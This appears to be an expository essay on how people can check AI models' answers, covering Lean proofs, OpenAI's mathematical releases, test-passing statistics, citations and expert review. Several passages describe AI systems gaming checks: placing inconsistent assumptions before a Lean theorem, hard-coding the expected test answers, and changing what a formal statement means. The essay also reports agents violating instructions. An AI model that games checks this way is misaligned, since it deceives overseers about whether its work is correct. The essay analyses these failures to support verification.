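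### People who misreport their own reasons

People often fail similar tests. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four pairs of stockings and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one, so position acted much like the hint in a hint test. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked.

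In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two photographed faces was more attractive, then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. Most people didn't notice, and many justified their choice by describing the face they had rejected.

People, therefore, don't mention every influence on their answers either. If the doctor believed only people who did, she could not believe her colleagues. But human failures don't make a model's reports more accurate. They are a reason to be cautious about both people's and models' explanations, and to rely on a stated reason mainly when someone can check it.

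In one respect, a model's reasons are easier to test than a person's. The doctor can open a new conversation with the model, leave out the patient's age and sex, and see whether its answer changes, whereas a colleague who has seen the patient can't forget those details and judge the case afresh.

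## Checking the answer without the model

When the doctor sends a urine sample for a porphobilinogen test, the laboratory staff don't need to know that a language model suggested porphyria. A raised level would support the diagnosis just as well if a colleague had suggested it or the doctor had picked it at random.

Duede's *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) uses cases like this to argue that an opaque network can suggest where to look without anyone having to justify its output, provided that people then establish the result by other means. The argument uses an old distinction in the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, which is how people come upon an idea, and the context of justification, which is their reasons for accepting it. Elsewhere Duede writes that independent verification makes opacity "epistemically irrelevant".

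His main example comes from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians suspected a link between the geometric and algebraic properties of knots but had no evidence for one. They trained a network to predict a knot's signature, an algebraic property, from its geometry. The network was right about 78% of the time, compared with about 25% by chance. They then found the three geometric quantities that contributed most to its predictions and used them to formulate a conjecture. They constructed knots that violated this conjecture, so they revised it and proved the new version. The proof doesn't depend on the network, so it would hold even if the network had made its predictions for bad reasons.

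Duede contrasts this with cases in which people treat a network's output as the finding itself, as when a biologist accepts a predicted protein shape without measuring the protein. Duede thinks that in such cases only an understanding of the network's internal logic could provide the justification scientists normally require. Durán would disagree, since he thinks evidence of reliability can be enough. Both can accept that a doctor with a clear laboratory result no longer needs to understand the network or have evidence that it is reliable.

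### Why checking can be cheaper than finding

Suppose someone asks a model for two whole numbers greater than one whose product is 8,051, and it answers 83 and 97. One multiplication shows that the answer is right. Without the answer, they could divide 8,051 by each prime in turn, starting with 2, but they would not find a factor until the 23rd prime, 83.

The gap widens quickly as the numbers grow. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in far less than a second, but nobody has published a method for ordinary computers to recover them from the product in a practical time. Some widely used encryption depends on this difference.

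A quick check also makes an unreliable source useful. If a model found the right factors only once in a thousand attempts, a program could multiply out all thousand answers and keep the one that worked.

Some answers are harder to check. If the model had answered that 8,051 is prime, no single multiplication could have confirmed it. Likewise, although a urine test can confirm porphyria, no single test can confirm that the doctor has missed nothing.

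### How a proof assistant works

Formal proof is the strictest check, though it applies only to statements that people can express in mathematics. Lean is a programming language in which people write both a statement and its proof as code. A small program called the kernel checks the proof and rejects it unless every step follows by fixed rules from definitions, axioms (statements accepted without proof) and results already proved. An author can leave a gap by writing "sorry", but Lean reports it.

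The kernel applies the same rules whether a person or a model wrote the proof. A reader therefore doesn't have to trust the model, but still has to trust the kernel, the axioms and the statement. The kernel is short enough for specialists to inspect, and others can write their own versions and compare the results.

Axioms need more attention. In a Lean community (2025) discussion, Jason Rute estimated that each added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. He also warned that an AI system could exploit quirks of Lean, for example by placing inconsistent assumptions before a theorem. If a theorem assumes that a number is both less than 3 and greater than 5, any conclusion follows, and the kernel will accept the proof. Rute thought such tricks had been rare so far.

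The formal statement is the hardest part to check by program, because only a person can say what she meant to prove. A formula copied from a textbook can mean something slightly different in Lean, where subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, and dividing by zero also gives 0. Someone who knows the subject has to compare the formal statement with the intended one, but this is usually much faster than checking the proof.

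Formal proof can settle doubts that experts can't resolve. The mathematician Peter Scholze spent much of 2019 on a theorem whose proof still left him with small doubts. In 2020 he challenged others to formalise the proof, and a team led by Johan Commelin verified it with only minor corrections. According to *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, the team did so without fully understanding the proof.

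Such work used to be too slow for most research. In September 2026 OpenAI released a 166-page solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. Its model took about 88 hours to find the solution and 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) estimates that people would have needed 132,800 working hours to formalise it. The estimate is rough because it assumes that a page of research takes 20 times as much effort as a page of a textbook.

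### When the formal proof and the written proof differ

A Lean proof shows that a theorem is true, but the paper published with it may still contain a faulty argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a simple example. They wanted to show that

*p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1

is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They wrote a deliberately wrong proof, which factorised *p*(*x*) as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². At *x* = 0 this gives −1, whereas *p*(0) is 1. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to turn their proof into Lean, it used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and produced a valid proof. Anyone who took the Lean check as a check of the written argument would have accepted a mistake.

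Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes release. One lemma in the paper bounds a function's first *m* derivatives by using *m* + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean result uses *m* + 5, so it proves less. They claim only that the Lean code doesn't guarantee that the written proof is right, not that the proof is wrong.

They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder for a computer than the halting problem, which no program can solve. So no program can translate every text faithfully, though a mathematician can still compare one theorem with its formal version.

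The mismatch probably doesn't threaten the main result. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two different proofs. Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can rely on the Lean version once she has checked the statement. That isn't enough for a mathematician who wants to use the paper's lemma, because nobody has formally verified the paper's version of it.

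### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they covered 372 groups of related results and came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the 372 main results, or about 156. OpenAI warned that some of the rest could have problems.

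For the formalised results, most of the remaining doubt is about whether the formal statements match the original problems. One manuscript is about the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are spread out. Under the Riemann hypothesis, all the zeros that matter have real part 1/2. The manuscript's weaker claim is that none has a real part above 7/8. The paper is 199 pages long, but its formal statement takes up nine lines and uses the definition of the zeta function from Lean's standard mathematical library. Leech and colleagues think this leaves little room for a misleading statement, and they point to a separate project that has repeated the check. As of 10 October, however, they knew of nobody who had confirmed the match for the formal statements across the whole release.

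People have to check the unformalised results by reading them. Formalising these results may be difficult because only a tiny proportion of the mathematical literature exists in Lean, according to researchers quoted in a Lean community (2026) discussion. A formal proof that uses earlier theorems isn't complete until someone has formalised those too.

One day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* attributes the discovery to OpenAI's own audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. Mathematicians could have read only a few of the 722 manuscripts within a day, so the three withdrawals don't establish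 an error rate.

Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, was not surprised that the error had spread between manuscripts. He told reporters that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified ones first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Other results in the release also depend on one another. A 62-page proof about which equations have solutions in fractions uses two other new results that nobody had confirmed by 10 October. If the proof and the two results each had an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that all three would be right is about 73%.

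Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, has since said he expects most of the results to prove correct or repairable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the results without Lean proofs. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts close to his field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal proof.

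Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. That would help people judge the unformalised results, especially if OpenAI included proofs that the model presented as complete but checkers rejected. A model that produced ten convincing but false proofs for every true one would need much closer checking than a model that usually reported its failures.

### Tests that wrong answers can pass

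Most answers don't come with a formal proof, and the available checks sometimes miss errors. Suppose a model writes a program to calculate drug doses, and a hospital tests it on 50 patients whose correct doses are known. Even if all 50 results are right, the program may fail for a child or someone with kidney disease if the 50 included no such patient. A formal proof could cover every possible patient, but only if someone first stated exactly what the correct dose is in each case.

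A pass should raise the hospital's confidence more if wrong programs rarely pass. Suppose 60% of the model's programs are right, and the test passes 99% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 programs, 594 right ones and 40 wrong ones pass, so a program that passes has a 594/634 chance of being right, or about 94%.

The same test is less reassuring on harder tasks. If only 5% of the model's programs are right, a program that passes still has just a 34% chance of being right. This is a particular problem when a system keeps writing new programs until one passes. It will nearly always find one eventually, and on tasks this hard, about two out of three of those programs will be wrong.

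Training a model to pass the test can make a pass almost useless as evidence that a program is correct. Such training scores a program that gives wrong doses as highly as a correct one if both pass. The model might learn to write programs that store the 50 expected answers and return them. The table shows the effect of training that raises the share of wrong programs that pass from 10% to 90%. In every row, 99% of correct programs pass.

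| | Programs that are right | Wrong programs that pass | Right programs among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 10% | 94% |
| Before training, on harder tasks | 5% | 10% | 34% |
| After training, with no gain in accuracy | 60% | 90% | 62% |
| After training, with a gain in accuracy | 70% | 90% | 72% |

In the last row, training has improved the model, but a pass is weaker evidence than before. The hospital can avoid this by testing with patients that neither the model nor its developer has seen, and by switching to new patients once the old ones have influenced training. The tests may also need checking, as the faults in SWE-bench Verified showed.

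Formal proof can also fail as a check. Bastounis and colleagues point out that if success means only that Lean accepts the code, a system can succeed by changing what the code means. Lean's kernel rejects every invalid step, but it accepts a valid proof even when the statement proved is not the intended one.

### Experiments

An experiment checks an answer against the thing the answer describes. The result supports the answer only if it would be less likely under the alternatives. The porphobilinogen test meets this condition when the alternative to porphyria is lead poisoning. A test for aminolevulinic acid, which also builds up during attacks of porphyria, would help the doctor less, because lead poisoning raises it too.

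Even a clear result may answer only part of her question. Some people with acute intermittent porphyria have raised porphobilinogen between attacks, so a high reading could show that the patient has the disease without showing that it is causing today's pain. The patient could also have appendicitis.

Duede's other example shows how a model can influence the experiment meant to check it. Geophysicists trained a network to predict where aftershocks follow an earthquake, and it reached an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.583 for the best existing theory. The geophysicists then found three physical quantities that explained nearly all the variation in the network's predictions. Duede considers the theory based on them justified independently of the network. That is right to the extent that the theory rests on established physics. But if researchers judged the theory's predictions on the earthquakes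 they had used to train the network, an error in that data could make both the theory and the network look good. Later earthquakes would be a more independent test.

### Cited sources

A model can also support its answer with references. A reference fails if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support the claim. The doctor can look up a title in seconds, but she has to read the article to find out whether it shows that a certain drug triggers attacks of porphyria. If she checks only that the article exists, many wrong answers can pass.

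Longer answers need more checking. If each of ten references had a 95% chance of supporting its claim, independently of the others, there would be a 40% chance that at least one did not. Even a reference that does support the claim shows only that someone published it. The article may be mistaken, and five articles may all repeat a single case report.

Sources can also expose a false claim about a correct answer. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that "open" on the site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, GPT-5 had been useful as a search tool, finding published work that Bloom had missed, but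 it had not solved the problems.

A formal proof would not have caught this mistake, because it shows that a theorem is true whether or not the theorem is new. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results, each with a proof that a computer could check (noze, *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, 2026). According to Scientific American, experts who read the paper found that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent work without properly citing it.

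### Expert review

Experts can judge things that no program can yet test, such as whether a method suits a question or whether the evidence supports a conclusion. They can also miss errors, favour their own approaches or run out of time. Expert review is weaker than the other checks in that its result depends more on who does it and how carefully. For many research questions, though, it is the only check available.

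Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used it to assess research by AI agents. They took questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the agents could not have memorised the answers or found them online. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering and wrote up their results. The original researchers then reviewed the agents' versions and rejected both. Repeating one of the studies with GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar outcome. Kirgis and colleagues also read the agents' full records and found recurring failures, including violations of instructions.

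The agents' work would probably have looked better if it had been judged by whether the code ran rather than by reviewers. Still, two papers are too few to estimate a success rate. A system whose work reviewers accepted half the time would have a 25% chance of getting two rejections. The reviewers knew the questions unusually well, but they may also have preferred their own answers. A rejection also doesn't show that every claim in a paper is false.

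Review also requires papers that people can understand. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee of Monash University describes a senior colleague who tried to read one of the 722 manuscripts, on a favourite problem of his. He told her that if he had received it as a journal editor, it would have gone straight into the bin. One of the people best placed to check the proof therefore hasn't been able to, though his reaction isn't evidence that the proof is wrong.

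### Answers nobody can check yet

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory. Such a proof would show that a framework central to modern physics is mathematically sound. OpenAI has not published the 1,147-page proof. A committee of five physicists will decide what to do with it, and they want to be convinced that it is correct before they release it. Until then, other mathematicians have little evidence beyond OpenAI's announcement and the model's earlier results.

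Once the laboratory has confirmed porphyria, the doctor faces a similar difficulty if she asks the model which of two treatments would help this patient more. If she gives one and the patient recovers, she still won't know whether the other would have worked better. A large trial could compare the treatments for the average patient, but the disease is so rare that such a trial may never have been run. She can check parts of the answer, such as whether either treatment is known to trigger attacks, but not the comparison she asked for.

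Past success is weaker evidence here than for diagnosis, because every recorded success comes from a question whose answer someone could check. Developers also train models largely on such questions, since they need to know which answers to reward. A model could therefore be much better at these questions than at those a doctor or a mathematician has no other way to answer.
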